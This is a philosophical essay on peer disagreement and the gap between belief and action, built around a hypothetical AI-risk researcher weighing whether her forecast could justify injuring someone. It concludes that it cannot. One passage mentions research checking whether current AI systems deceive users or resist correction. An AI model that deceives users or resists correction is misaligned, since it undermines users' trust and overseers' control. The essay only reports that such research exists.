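Kelly's early defence of the steadfast view, which philosophers call the right-reasons view, compares Mara's evidence before and after she hears from her peer. Before, she has the first-order evidence about AI. Afterwards, her evidence also includes the facts that she, a competent judge, took it to support 0.6 and that an equally competent judge took it to support 0.02. The two opinions deserve equal weight, so they cancel out and leave her with the evidence she started with. If 0.6 was the right response to that evidence before, it still is.

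Critics object that Mara's confidence in her own competence was already part of her evidence before the peer spoke, so cancelling it removes some of that evidence. Kelly has since abandoned the argument because he now thinks that when the share of her evidence favouring suspending judgement grows, she must move at least somewhat towards suspending it. Michael Titelbaum has defended a version of the view on different grounds. He argues that a mistake about what rationality requires is itself a failure of rationality, so a correct response to the evidence remains correct however much misleading evidence we receive about our reasoning.

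If this is right, Mara may keep her belief at 0.6 as long as the evidence supports it. But she cannot check whether it does without relying on the reasoning her peers reject. She would feel just as entitled to her view if she had misread the evidence. And anyone who has to judge her claim would first need to settle the dispute about AI, which they cannot do.

On Kelly's later "total evidence" view, what it is rational to believe depends on both the first-order evidence and the opinions of peers. In Kelly's example, the evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but two people misread it and arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. If they split the difference, they agree on 0.8. Kelly finds it implausible that 0.8 could become rational just because they compared notes. One reply is that misleading evidence is still evidence. A logician who overlooks a subtle error in a proof, and whose capable colleague overlooks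 it too, may well be rational in believing that the proof works. Another reply, from Christensen, is that the two people responded properly to each other's opinions, although their final credence is faulty because they began by misreading the evidence.

The total evidence view helps Mara only a little. Even if the research on AI supported 0.6, her peers' dissent would count against that figure, so she would have to lower her estimate somewhat, though perhaps not to 0.31. The more peers she has, the more she would have to lower it.

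### Whether both sides can be rational

Permissivism is the view that the same evidence can support more than one attitude to the same claim. If it is true, the peers' 0.02 need not mean that anyone has made a mistake. Suppose that before seeing any research, Mara put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.13, because she thought that creating something more capable than ourselves would be unlike any earlier invention. Her peers started at 0.002, because new technologies have hardly ever caused disasters on that scale. They then all study the same research and agree that it multiplies the odds of a catastrophe by ten. Mara arrives at 0.6 and her peers at 0.02, and all of them have followed the rules of probability.

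Christensen meant the example of the two doctors and the painful treatment to make this attitude look unstable, and also argues the point without the example. If the colleague's way of weighing the evidence generally leads to beliefs as accurate as one's own, one needs a reason to think one's own belief is more accurate this time. If it doesn't, one needs a reason to call it equally rational.

Justin draws a related distinction between peers in rationality and peers in accuracy. Mara and her peers may all be rational, but they cannot all have the most accurate credence that the evidence allows. Conciliationism assumes only that they are equally likely to be accurate. Permissivism could therefore show that Mara is rational, but it gives her no reason to think that 0.6 is more accurate than 0.02.

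Mara might say that she has such a reason but cannot put it into words. Peter van Inwagen has defended steadfastness by appealing to this kind of incommunicable insight. After years of reading about how AI systems fail, Mara may have a feel for the danger that no summary of her arguments conveys. Richard Feldman replies with a case in which two people with equally good eyesight look out of the same window. One seems to see the dean standing in the courtyard, and the other seems to see nobody there. Neither can share their visual experience, yet both should become much less confident when they learn that they disagree. Mara's peers have private impressions too, so she would need a reason to think hers are better, other than the fact that they are hers.

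Jennifer Lackey's "justificationist" view allows a more specific advantage. We usually know more about ourselves than about other people, such as whether we are sober, sincere and paying attention. If a colleague denies that 2 + 2 = 4, something must be badly wrong with one of us, and this personal information makes it reasonable to think it's the colleague. But Lackey applies this only where one's belief was very highly justified before the disagreement. Christensen says even that may not be enough. We can be almost certain that a friend's lottery ticket has lost, even after checking the number, and still have to take the friend seriously on hearing "I won!". A forecast about unprecedented events is far less secure than arithmetic, and someone sober, sincere and attentive could arrive at 0.02.

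Most of these defences also work best against a single opponent. As the Stanford entry points out, private insight or self-trust may justify favouring one's own view over that of one peer, but it does not seem to justify favouring it over that of a large majority. The right-reasons view is the exception, because it allows someone who has read the evidence correctly to keep a belief that every other competent person rejects. Many philosophers regard this as a reason to reject the view.

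### Whether conciliationism defeats itself

Mara could instead argue against the equal weight view. Weatherson points out that it is itself a philosophical position that many able philosophers reject, so its defenders seem bound by their own view to stop believing it. Justin sets out Dixon's further argument that any defence of conciliationism will rely on some premise that other philosophers dispute, so its defenders would have to give up that premise too.

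One reply is that a principle can be true even when we cannot reasonably believe it. Christensen illustrates this with a very modest principle. Suppose I have thought about a question for ten minutes, and then learn that a thousand people, mostly cleverer and better informed than I am, have studied it at length and independently agreed that I am wrong. Then I should give up my view. Hardly anyone would deny this. If a thousand such people rejected the principle itself, following it would mean giving it up, but nobody thinks that this would make it false.

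Elga instead exempts conciliationism from its own demands, because a fundamental rule for forming beliefs cannot recommend ignoring itself. Littlejohn (2020) suggests that it might be right to be dogmatically conciliatory. Some critics think such an exemption looks arbitrary. Justin avoids this exemption by using degrees of confidence. If eight philosophers give conciliationism a credence of 0.7 and two give it 0.1, the average is 0.58, so its defenders could conciliate with everyone and still think it more likely true than not. Actual opinion among philosophers may not be that favourable. Christensen admitted in an interview with 3:16 AM to being slightly more confident in conciliationism than the view allows.

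Self-defeat is a real problem for conciliationists, but it barely helps Mara's case. At worst, it shows that we cannot rationally be sure of a general theory about disagreement. She would still have to explain why her estimate in this dispute deserves more trust than nine others.

### Moral conviction and factual forecasts

Conciliationism looks least attractive in moral disputes. Fritz (2016), in *Conciliationism and Moral Spinelessness*, argues that conciliationists cannot explain why we may hold on to some of our most secure moral beliefs when others reject them. Suppose someone believes that homosexuality is morally permissible and meets many people who deny it. She could treat the dispute as being about that question only, and distrust her opponents because of their other mistaken views about sex and marriage. Fritz thinks this invites dogmatism, because it lets people dismiss their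 opponents too easily. Or she could treat the dispute as so wide that, once she sets aside everything in it, she has no reason left to trust her opponents. But they still agree with her about much of morality, such as that cruelty and breaking promises are wrong, and this is a reason to trust their judgement. Fritz concludes that, either way, a conciliationist will have to weaken some beliefs that everyone should be allowed to keep.

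Fritz and McPherson, in *Moral Steadfastness and Metaethics*, compare that dispute with a mistake in arithmetic. Several friends work out an 18 per cent tip on a $45 bill. One gets $8.10, but many of the others get $8.20. It seems that the first should become less confident, even though $8.10 is correct, but that the defender of gay people's rights should not. Importance does not explain the difference, because the friend should still become less confident if the same sum gave the code for disarming a bomb that would otherwise kill thousands. Fritz and McPherson suggest that giving way on a moral question may be a moral failing. They grant for the sake of argument that steadfastness is more often appropriate in morality.

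The comparison counts against Mara even if moral steadfastness is legitimate. Fritz and McPherson limit steadfastness to pure moral disagreements, which don't depend on a dispute about other facts. If two people disagree about imprisoning a suspect only because they disagree about whether she committed the murder, doubt about the murder should make them doubt the punishment too. Mara's 0.6 is a factual claim about what will happen. She may feel that abandoning it would betray the people in danger, but the bomb example suggests that high stakes are no reason to stop listening to people who have made the same calculation.

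She could be steadfast about a purely moral part of her case, such as how much harm to one person a given reduction in risk can justify. But someone who thinks it is seriously wrong to injure that person has the same right to be steadfast. Not everyone accepts that moral beliefs are special in this way. *Disagreements in moral intuition as defeaters* argues that we rely on our own moral intuitions without first checking how reliable they are, and that we cannot justify treating an intuition differently merely because it is our own. It concludes that we should also trust other people's intuitions by default, and suspend judgement when a disagreement is purely a clash of intuitions. Küspert (2023), in *Conciliating to avoid moral scepticism*, argues that conciliating about morality helps us avoid scepticism, though many fear it does the opposite.

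### Believing while doubting one's evidence

Mara might try to respect her peers without changing her belief. She could keep it at 0.6 but admit that their dissent makes her doubt whether her evidence supports that number. Philosophers call this level-splitting because it combines a confident belief about the world with doubt about the grounds for that belief.

Justin retells a standard example that shows why this is both tempting and strange. A pilot calculates from her gauges that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her calculation is correct, and the readings make it 99 per cent likely that she will get there. Then her co-pilot points out that at this altitude they may have hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning but leaves people feeling clear-headed. Pilots with hypoxia get such calculations right only half the time. A level-splitting pilot would say that there is enough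 fuel, but that she doubts whether her readings show this.

Sophie Horowitz has argued that it is irrational to hold a belief while thinking that one's evidence does not support it. The pilot must ask how she came to have a true belief about the fuel. If she did not get there by assessing her evidence well, she must think she was lucky. She could also reason that since there is enough fuel and her evidence suggests otherwise, the evidence must be misleading. But someone who thinks her evidence does not support a particular belief should change that belief.

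Turnbull and Sampson, in *How Rational Level-Splitting Beliefs Can Help You Respond to Moral Disagreement*, defend a milder combination that escapes both objections. Peyton thinks eating animals is wrong. Brenna, whom Peyton regards as a peer, thinks it is permissible, partly because their culture accepts it. Peyton doesn't think the culture's practices are relevant. She can consistently believe that eating animals is wrong, that her own reasons support this, and that the reasons as Brenna understands them do not. She doesn't have to think she was lucky, because she still believes she chose and weighed the right considerations. Turnbull and Sampson think this lets her be humble without being servile. Using Lackey's view as their example, they add that Peyton needs a high degree of justified confidence both that eating animals is wrong and that cultural practices are irrelevant to whether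 it is.

Mara could adopt a similar attitude. She might think that the long record of exaggerated fears about technology is weak evidence about AI, while recognising that anyone who took that record seriously would arrive at a much lower estimate. This would make her more courteous in argument and might help her see what would change her mind. But it is a small concession. She would be admitting that her peers' estimate follows from their assumptions, which hardly anyone would deny, without admitting that her own assumptions might be the mistaken ones.

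Turnbull and Sampson suggest a larger concession, which is to lower one's credence in a disputed claim while still believing it. They regard this as a way of showing respect for a peer. But Mara's credence is 0.6, barely above one half, so she could not lower it far before it became odd to say that she still expected a catastrophe. Turnbull and Sampson also warn that holding on to a belief can be rash when the risk of being wrong is too great.

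### What a steadfast believer must concede

In his early work, Kelly argued that a peer's contrary opinion is evidence about how good one's grounds for a claim are, but not about the claim itself (2005). So even on a view that lets Mara keep her belief at 0.6, the dissent is relevant to whether she has reasoned well.

Mara should also admit how unreliable people in her position are likely to be. Suppose ten people answer a yes-or-no question independently, each with a 60 per cent chance of being right. If nine give one answer and the tenth gives the other, the chance that the tenth is right is only about 4 per cent. This result depends heavily on independence. If the nine had copied from one another so much that they amounted to only two independent opinions, the chance would be 40 per cent. Mara is estimating a probability, not answering yes or no, so the arithmetic cannot give the chance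 that 0.6 is the right answer. But if all she knew about a dispute was that one person disagreed with nine equally competent people, she would bet on the nine. She may think she is an exception, but most people who were outnumbered and wrong would think the same.

Psychological experiments give her another reason for caution. In a typical study of advice-taking, people estimate a quantity, such as the year of a historical event, then see someone else's estimate and give a final answer. Researchers measure the weight people give the advice by how far their answer moves towards it, so a weight of 50 per cent means moving halfway. On average, people move towards the advice but by less than half. If Mara gave a single peer a weight of 40 per cent, for example, she would move from 0.6 to about 0.37.

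People therefore tend to favour their own opinions somewhat, even in tasks where they have no special insight. Some of this may be reasonable, since participants often know little about the person advising them. An average may also hide the difference between people who ignore advice and people who adopt it completely. The experiments do not refute the steadfast view, because they measure what people do and not what they ought to do. But they show that feeling entitled to stand firm is poor evidence of being entitled to. Mara would probably have some of that feeling whether or not her reasoning was good. By keeping her belief at exactly 0.6, she gives her peers' opinions no weight, much less than the average participant gives a stranger's.

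The case for Mara revising her credence seems stronger than the case for keeping it, especially if she has several peers who reached their views independently. But it is not conclusive, because conciliationists have not agreed on a satisfactory rule for revising credences, and the right-reasons view still has able defenders. So we will assume, for the sake of argument, that Mara has read the evidence correctly and may rationally keep her credence at 0.6.

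## Deciding whether a rational belief is enough to permit harm

Even if Mara's credence of 0.6 is rational, her argument is still missing the premise that a rational belief is enough to permit the harm. People who reject this premise think there is a belief-action gap, a difference between what justifies holding a belief and what justifies acting on it in ways that harm others. Most philosophers who have argued for such a gap were thinking of religion, abortion or eating animals. They explain the gap in different ways, and under some of their explanations Mara would still be permitted to cause the harm.

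### Kant's inquisitor

In *Religion within the Limits of Bare Reason* (1793), Kant describes an inquisitor who is sure of his church's teaching and condemns a heretic, otherwise a good citizen, to death. Kant concludes that the inquisitor had no conscience at all, rather than a mistaken one. He argues that killing someone for his faith is certainly wrong unless God has ordered it. The inquisitor believes God has, but his only evidence is old documents that other people wrote and interpreted. Even someone who seemed to receive a command directly from God could be mistaken, as Abraham could have been when he thought God had told him to kill his son.

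The verdict is based on Kant's rule that one must be certain an act is not wrong before doing it. Kant contrasts this with probabilism, the view that it is enough to think an act may well be right. Mara's confidence is only 0.6, so she fails Kant's test by a wide margin, and we can show this without mentioning her peers.

The inquisitor fails Kant's demand for certainty, but so does nearly everyone else. Someone who sees a stranger running at her with a knife cannot be certain that the knife isn't made of rubber, and no jury is ever certain of its verdict. If refraining might also be wrong, the rule permits neither acting nor refraining. But part of Kant's point survives without the demand for certainty. The inquisitor sets a doctrine that rests on a long chain of testimony against a prohibition that hardly anyone doubts, and his sincerity doesn't make the doctrine any more certain. The doctrine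 would be just as uncertain if everyone in the country shared it, though, so the example shows that the doctrine is less certain than the prohibition, but not that disagreement makes it so.

### Moral caution

Matheson (2016), in *Moral Caution and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, does give dissent a part. The Moral Caution principle applies to someone who has considered whether an act is permissible, and it forbids the act if two conditions hold:

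1. Given her evidence, she ought either to believe that the act is a serious moral wrong or to suspend judgement about whether it is.
2. She knows that it is not wrong to refrain.

A later paper, *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement*, illustrates this with a car crusher. Vlad is loading a car into the machine at a junkyard when his friend Lola screams that her daughter has climbed into the car. Another friend, Marco, hasn't seen the girl but is quite sure she isn't inside. Vlad should suspend judgement about where she is, and he knows there is nothing wrong with leaving the car alone, so he may not crush it until he has checked, even if it is in fact empty. If Uri has a second remote control for the machine and knows that the car is empty, Uri may crush it. Vlad's ignorance therefore defeats a permission he would otherwise have had.

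The principle does not forbid an act that is 89 per cent likely to be permissible just because an alternative is 93 per cent likely to be permissible. It can only remove permissions, so Mara could not use it to argue that caution about AI allows her to injure someone.

Disagreement affects whether the first condition is met. Matheson argues that when experts are widely divided over a moral question, anyone who knows this, including an expert, should suspend judgement. If ten sources are evenly split on whether a deadline has passed, it would be foolish to believe the first one you ask. When one view clearly dominates among the experts, it is reasonable to adopt it.

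On Matheson's account, dissent restricts what we may do by first restricting what we may believe. A steadfast believer rejects that first step. If she can rationally go on believing that the injury would not be a serious wrong, the principle's first condition is not met, so it does not apply to her. The principle supports a gap between rational belief and permission to harm only for people who have given up that belief in response to dissent, or ought to have.

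Mara may find it harder to escape than other steadfast believers would. Vlad suspends judgement about a plain fact, whether the girl is in the car. The corresponding facts for Mara are whether a catastrophe is coming and whether the injury would help avert it. Her credence in the first alone is 0.6, which seems to call for suspending judgement whatever her peers think. The later paper says there is no agreed way to translate probabilities into belief and suspension, but treats 89 per cent as safely above the range for suspension. A steadfast believer with a credence of 0.95 could use that to argue that she need not suspend judgement, but Mara's credence is too low. She could reply that she is confident the injury is permissible even at 0.6 because so much is at stake. But that is a moral claim about risk, and her study of AI gives her no special authority on it.

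Mara might dispute the second condition instead. If billions of people may die, standing by could itself be a serious wrong, and Matheson allows that the principle does not apply when someone knows of no permissible option. But Mara has claimed only that she may injure someone, and if injuring is merely permitted, she may also refrain. To doubt that refraining is permissible, she has to think she might have a duty to injure. We seldom think people have a duty to inflict serious harm in defence of others, least of all when it is unclear whether the target is liable. If she refrained, she could still argue, campaign and support legislation.

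The reply does reveal a weakness in the principle. The worse the catastrophe someone predicts, the more easily they can doubt that it is permissible to refrain from harm. Kant's inquisitor could say that if God has really commanded the execution, sparing the heretic would be a sin. If the principle stops applying whenever someone believes that enough is at stake, it protects people least when believers pose the greatest danger to them.

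### Letting ignorance or dissent decide

One way to strengthen the principle is to require knowledge. In *Don't Know, Don't Kill*, Guerrero (2007) argues against the thesis that people who act from ignorance are culpable only if they are culpable for being ignorant. If that thesis were true, Mara could defend herself by pointing out how diligently she had studied. According to *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement*, Guerrero's own principle is that if someone knows that she doesn't know whether a living thing has significant moral status, she is blameworthy for killing it unless she believes that something of great moral significance compels her to.

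The principle is about killing and moral status, but we can adapt it to liability, so that it forbids injuring someone when you know that you don't know whether they are liable to be injured. Being steadfast would not help Mara here, because a belief can be rational without being knowledge, and someone with a credence of 0.6 can hardly claim to know. Unlike Moral Caution, the principle also applies when there is no option she knows to be permissible. But its exception would exempt her, since she believes, as any fanatic would, that something of great significance compels her. Requiring her to know this would make the principle too strict, because it would condemn people who use force on excellent evidence that falls short of knowledge. The dignitary in Bolinger's example, whose extraordinarily reliable source turned out to be wrong, seemed blameless.

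Another possible repair is a rule that nobody may seriously injure a person who poses no immediate and visible threat if many competent people have independently considered the justification and rejected it. The rule would still apply to Mara if she remained steadfast in her belief, because it does not depend on what she ought to believe. It also makes no exception for high stakes.

This principle would sometimes protect the guilty, since competent people can all be wrong. It applies only to threats that are not immediate, which limits this problem because there is usually time to persuade others or go to the authorities. A dishonest company might also pay experts to disagree, but the principle counts only people who reached their views independently, which we can check with the same tests as before.

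A deeper objection is that the principle seems arbitrary. Lola's scream matters to Vlad because it is evidence about where her daughter is. If Mara has already taken her peers' opinions into account as evidence and has rationally kept her own, it is not obvious why their dissent should count again. That would be more like holding a vote, which she never agreed to. A defender of the principle needs to explain why dissent should restrict what Mara does even when it gives her no further reason to change her belief. Perhaps we owe other people a justification they could share before we use force on them, or perhaps people who override this kind of dissent are usually mistaken.

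### Nagel's higher standard

Nagel (1987) develops the first of these reasons in *Moral Conflict and Political Legitimacy* by asking why a Catholic who believes that nobody outside the Church can be saved should not use the state to promote Catholicism. She thinks her belief is justified, so telling her that justified religious belief is impossible will not help. Nagel instead distinguishes what justifies believing something from what justifies appealing to that belief when we use political power. The second requires a higher standard of objectivity, and Nagel calls holding back a belief that does not meet it "epistemological restraint".

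When we believe something we take it to be true, but from the outside, our believing it is very different from its being true. If the Catholic can offer others no way to tell the two apart except by assuming that she is right, her appeal to the truth is only an appeal to the fact that she believes it. None of us would accept being coerced merely because somebody else believes something. Nagel also supports the high standard with a Kantian argument that forcing people to serve an end they cannot share comes close to treating them as mere means.

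A belief must pass two tests to meet the standard. First, the believer must be able to present her grounds to others so that they can judge on the same basis. Faith and revelation fail this test because telling people about a revelation does not give it to them. Second, she must expect there to be an explanation of why others are wrong that does not simply repeat that they are wrong, such as a gap in their evidence or a flaw in their reasoning. She need not know what the explanation is, but she must believe that her own belief would survive a full examination of theirs.

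Mara does fairly well on the first test because her peers have read all the arguments she has read. If some of her confidence comes from a feel for the danger that she cannot put into words, that part fails the test. But the test may be too strict, since eyewitnesses cannot show others what they saw either, and we would be unwise to ignore them.

The second test is harder for her to pass. Some of her peers may be assuming that AI will progress slowly, but correcting for that brought their estimate only to about 0.1. And if permissivism makes her belief rational, her peers need not have made any error. They may disagree with her only because they have different starting points, which is close to what Nagel calls "a bare confrontation between incompatible personal points of view". A stronger permissivist defence of her belief therefore makes Nagel's test harder for her to pass. She could answer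 that starting points are a matter of judgement, and Nagel accepts that reasonable people judge the same evidence differently. But she would then have to give a reason for her starting point that her peers could assess.

Nagel's account applies to political institutions. Nagel says explicitly that it does not cover the justification of action generally, because having to justify everything we do in impersonal terms would be intolerably intrusive. But this limit is supposed to protect our freedom to live our own lives and choose how to benefit others. Injuring a stranger by force is much more like the coercion that led Nagel to set a high standard.

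Nagel also treats preventing harm as an uncontroversial ground for coercion, since nobody wants to be injured, robbed or killed. Mara would say that she is only trying to prevent harm. But the agreement is only that such harms are bad. Mara and her peers disagree about whether this person is about to cause one, and the only injury they all agree would occur is the one she would inflict.

In Nagel's view, most empirical disagreements pass both tests, and the dispute about AI may well pass them too. People may use a belief that passes as a premise in political argument, and a majority may then act on it even though reasonable people still disagree. If Mara's belief passes, she would be entitled to ask for a law based on her forecast, but nothing in Nagel's argument suggests that she may enforce the belief alone.

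### Reasoning that nobody can test

In a footnote, Nagel suggests that the standard might also exclude disagreements that rest on "exceptionally subtle and difficult forms of reasoning" whose results we cannot test in any other way. Nagel does not pursue the idea, but some arguments for AI catastrophe seem to fit this description. Only the catastrophe itself could conclusively test their conclusion, and they depend on predictions about what systems more capable than any that now exist would want and do, and how people would respond.

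Other parts of the case are easier to test. Researchers can check whether present systems deceive their users or resist correction, and their findings may support taking the danger seriously. But getting from such findings, or from a good record of forecasting AI progress, to 0.6 takes further steps that nobody can check in advance, and Mara and her peers differ most on those steps.

Her peers' 0.02 also depends on steps that nobody can check, so if the footnote excludes her number, it excludes theirs too, and it cannot show that AI is safe. Excluding both numbers is enough in Mara's case, because she needs a positive justification for injuring someone, whereas her target needs no forecast to be entitled not to be injured. The footnote would be much less attractive as a rule for governments, because it might stop them from preparing for any unprecedented danger until it was too late.

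Joseph Raz argued against the idea of a higher standard in *Facing Diversity* (1990). He said that when we ask whether one of our beliefs is justified, we already look at it from outside, because the fact that a belief is ours is no evidence for it. On his view, a justified belief therefore has no further impersonal test to pass, and we should give up an unjustified one rather than keep it for private use. Nagel came to accept that the argument for a higher standard had failed, and in *Equality and Partiality* (1991) he based toleration on a moral claim about what people could reasonably reject.

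Raz's reply seems right that Mara need not regard her credence as second-rate because others reject it. But it does not show that every justified belief is justified enough to permit injuring somebody. A court needs more proof to imprison a person than a neighbour needs to reasonably suspect them. If harming someone requires more than a justified belief, that is probably because of what we owe the person we would harm. Explaining the difference does not seem to require a special kind of knowledge that belongs to public life.

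### Restraint without modesty

If the reason for restraint is purely moral, Mara might be able to respect it while thinking that everyone who disagrees with her is a fool. Leland and van Wietmarschen (2012), in *Reasonableness, Intellectual Modesty, and Reciprocity in Political Justification*, argue that this combination is unstable. They discuss political liberalism, which asks citizens to decide fundamental political questions by appealing only to considerations they can reasonably expect all other reasonable people to accept. A citizen might hold back her other convictions out of intellectual modesty, because she recognises that the most competent people disagree about them. Or she might think that the most competent people all agree with her, but hold back because it would be wrong to expect so much competence of everybody else.

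Their example is Sarah, who believes that human life has a soul from conception and that abortion is therefore wrong. Suppose she thinks that all the best judges share this view. She may put other people's dissent down to pride or laziness, in which case it is hard to see why she should make allowances for it. If she thinks instead that they can't follow the reasoning, she can point out that governments constantly rely on economic theories most citizens can't follow, and that this does not seem disrespectful. She also believes that if she holds back, the state is likely to legalise murder. The higher the stakes, the more effort and competence she seems entitled to demand of others.

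If Sarah believes that the best judges disagree, she has a reason for restraint that does not weaken as the stakes rise, because a question does not become easier when the answer matters more. Leland and van Wietmarschen do not claim that this reason always outweighs the others, and Sarah may still be badly torn.

Mara believes the stakes are about as high as they could be, so a restraint that weakened as the stakes rose would be weakest when the person she wants to injure most needed protection. She has a more stable reason for restraint because she accepts that her peers are as competent as she is. She would lose that reason if she convinced herself that they were complacent or corrupt, which is one more reason to be suspicious of that conclusion.

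Leland and van Wietmarschen are writing about which arguments citizens may use, while Mara would be using force. Her target's right not to be injured gives her a moral reason for restraint that Sarah lacks, and that reason doesn't depend on anyone's competence. But a large enough disaster can sometimes justify infringing a right, so modesty is still relevant to whether Mara may act.

The second qualification is a worry they raise themselves, that this kind of modesty may put rational pressure on people to become less confident. They call it the most serious challenge their argument poses to political liberalism, and they do not resolve it. If conciliationists are right, Mara's modesty should already have lowered her credence, leaving less of a gap to defend, whereas on the steadfast view she can be both modest and confident.

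### A rule for fallible people

The other possible reason for letting dissent restrict action is that people who override it are usually wrong. This can matter even to someone who happens to be right, and a distinction from Miriam Schoenfield's *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence* (2018) helps explain how. The best plan to follow, meaning the one that would work best if we carried it out perfectly, may differ from the best plan to make, which depends on how we would actually carry it out.

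For the pilot who may be short of oxygen, "Believe whatever the gauges support" is an excellent plan to follow. But if she makes that plan, she will believe whatever she thinks the gauges support, and she may well have miscalculated. She would do better to plan to doubt her arithmetic whenever there are signs of hypoxia. Schoenfield argues that the steadfast view does best if we assess plans by how accurate our beliefs would be when we followed them, but that if we assess them as plans to make, the best view is one on which evidence of our own unreliability should affect our beliefs.

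The same distinction applies to harm. "Injure someone only when this is really needed to prevent a catastrophe" might be a fine plan, but nobody can simply decide to carry it out, because a person who tries will injure someone when she is convinced that it is needed. We therefore have to ask how often such people are right. In the earlier yes-or-no example, someone who disagreed with nine equally reliable people was right about 4 per cent of the time. If such lone dissenters made it a rule to act on their convictions, they would act wrongly about 26 times for each time they acted rightly. If the other nine amounted to only two independent opinions, that 26 would fall to one and a half.

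To argue that preventing a catastrophe justifies 26 mistaken injuries, Mara would have to assume that the one correct injury would prevent it, which even people who share her fears deny. She would also have to be willing to tell the other 26 victims that their injuries were acceptable for the sake of preventing it.

Her better objection is that, by assumption, she has read the evidence correctly, so it seems unfair to judge her by the average performance of people who haven't. But she can't use her correctness as a guide, because those who have misread the evidence are just as convinced that they have read it well. Exempting people who are right from the rule would in practice exempt everyone who feels sure. Her correctness may affect how we should judge the act afterwards, in the light of all the facts, but neither she nor anyone assessing her claim beforehand can use it to set her apart.

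Schoenfield applies the argument to belief. If it works there, Mara should lower her credence, and the question of a gap between belief and action never arises. But the argument could fail for belief and still work for harm, because plans for the two can deserve different verdicts. If Mara holds out against her peers and is wrong, she bears most of the consequences, and other people may even gain from hearing the case against their view. If she injures someone and is wrong, the victim suffers for a plan they had no say in. A community could sensibly encourage its members to defend unpopular forecasts but forbid them to hurt anyone because of those forecasts. This difference seems to be the most promising basis for a belief-action gap, because it does not require Mara to think worse of her own reasoning.

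The argument does depend on which group we place her in. Mara might compare herself with people who have studied AI for years, while her critics might compare her with everyone who has ever felt called to use violence to prevent a disaster. She could find a flattering group for almost any belief. The comparison should at least take into account that she would be using serious force over the objections of people she regards as equally good judges, since that is what makes her case controversial.

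### Believing without using the belief

In *Persistent disagreement*, Elgin distinguishes belief from acceptance, which lets us describe someone who keeps a belief but doesn't act on it. For Elgin, believing something means feeling that it is so, which we can't choose to do. Accepting it is a voluntary policy of using it as a premise in reasoning or as a basis for action when our interest is in finding things out. A woman who was frightened by a frog as a child may still feel that frogs are dangerous but let her toddler wade in the frog pond, because she refuses to reason from that feeling.

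Elgin uses the distinction to defend standing firm. If palaeontologists accepted no claim about the Neanderthals that a peer disputed, they would have hardly any premises left. When the evidence is equivocal and both sides are competent, it may be better for each to develop and test its own view. *Elgin's Community-Oriented Steadfastness* (Kraay 2019) adds evidence from psychology that groups with diverse opinions do better at many intellectual tasks. In one experiment, groups with genuine dissenters did better than groups in which someone only played devil's advocate. Mara's colleagues may therefore be better off if she really does stand firm.

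But Elgin's defence covers only uses of a belief that serve inquiry. Mara may use it to justify building research on the assumption that a catastrophe is likely, and publishing conclusions that her peers reject. Injuring someone would not help anyone find out whether she is right. She can accept her forecast for research and decline to accept it as a reason to harm someone, just as the frightened mother believes one thing and acts on another.

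Elgin's other example is a jury whose members have heard the same evidence but disagree about which witness to trust. Each juror may rationally keep their own opinion while recognising that the others are rational too, and the result is a hung jury. Where the law requires a unanimous verdict, a juror who is convinced of the defendant's guilt cannot have the defendant punished, even if the juror is right and nobody has given a good reason for doubt. Many people already accept this belief-action gap, in which dissent stops a juror from acting on a belief without requiring the juror to give it up.

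Mara could point out that a prosecutor can usually try again after a hung jury, whereas nobody gets a second chance after a catastrophe. This difference shows why a single peer's dissent should not always count as a veto. But it doesn't show that a frustrated juror may punish the defendant personally, even when a retrial is impossible.

Elgin's distinction shows that a person can coherently keep a belief while refusing to use it, but Elgin does not provide a rule for deciding when to withhold acceptance. The reason for refusing has to come either from how unreliable people in Mara's position tend to be or from what Mara owes the person she would injure.

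### Commitments that outlast the evidence

Mara might reply that a commitment can justify acting even after the evidence has weakened. Buchak defends a view of this kind in *A Faithful Response to Disagreement*. On her view, someone who learns that a peer disagrees should lower their credence, but may sometimes keep the belief as a "conviction". They may do so only if their credence was high before the disagreement, it is middling rather than low afterwards, and there are benefits they can get only if they stay committed to the claim and the claim is true.

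In a simple model, a true belief has a value of 1, a false belief 0, and agnosticism 0.75, so believing a claim is worthwhile only at a credence above 0.75. Suppose that staying committed to a true claim adds 0.6 to that value. Someone whose credence fell from 0.9 to 0.5 after learning that a peer disagrees can expect 0.5 × 1.6 = 0.8 from keeping the belief, and only 0.75 from becoming agnostic. She therefore does better to keep the belief, even though a credence of 0.5 would be too low for her to form it in the first place.

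Buchak thinks the benefits come mainly from projects and relationships that need constancy. A nun cannot leave the convent whenever her credence dips, and people trying to relieve poverty or cure a disease will achieve little if they stop at every doubt. Disagreements about a restaurant bill involve no such benefits, so in those cases one should become agnostic.

Mara meets the conditions poorly. Her starting credence of 0.6 is not high, and it falls to 0.31 after she hears from one peer. Even if we set the value of agnosticism at 0.5, the lowest the model allows, the benefit of commitment would then have to exceed 0.61 for her to keep the belief. With nine peers, her credence falls to 0.078 and the benefit would have to exceed 5.4, more than five times the value of having a true belief. Buchak accepts that a person who meets many independent dissenters and no supporters should rethink her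 commitments.

A more confident believer might meet all three conditions, but the model still leaves out the person she would injure. The worst outcome in the model is that she holds a false belief. Suppose we add a harm to somebody else, *h*, which occurs if the claim is false. In the example above, keeping the commitment is then worth 0.8 − 0.5*h*, which is less than 0.75 when *h* exceeds 0.1. We shouldn't take the exact figure seriously, because injuries and beliefs do not share a natural unit, but it does show that the advantage of commitment was small enough for a little harm to others to cancel it.

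Mara could restore the balance by adding the survival of humanity to the benefits, but the result would then depend almost entirely on the size of the stakes rather than on her commitment. Constancy would not help her much anyway, because an injury is a single act, not a project that fails if she wavers. Also, if Mara's forecast is mistaken, her target suffers for her constancy, whereas the nun suffers for her own if her faith is mistaken. Buchak's argument does give Mara a reason to spend years campaigning through periods of doubt, because a campaign is a project that needs constancy.

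### Acting as if the belief were false

Nagel states the obvious objection to any gap between belief and action, that we would have to defer to people we think are wrong and not act on what we believe. Mara, for example, would have to act as if no catastrophe were coming even though she rationally expects one.

Mara doesn't have to act as if there were no danger. She may change careers because of it, give money to prevent it and spend her evenings writing to legislators. In Elgin's terms, to withhold acceptance from a claim is to use neither the claim nor its denial as a premise, so Mara can decline to use the forecast as a premise for injuring someone without assuming that all will be well. This isn't level-splitting, because she need not doubt that her evidence supports 0.6.

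We ask the same of people in other roles. A judge who is privately certain that a defendant is guilty must still acquit if the admissible evidence is too weak. A researcher who is sure a drug works may not slip it into patients' food. Both can keep their beliefs, but evidence that justifies a confident belief does not always give a person authority over someone else's body or freedom.

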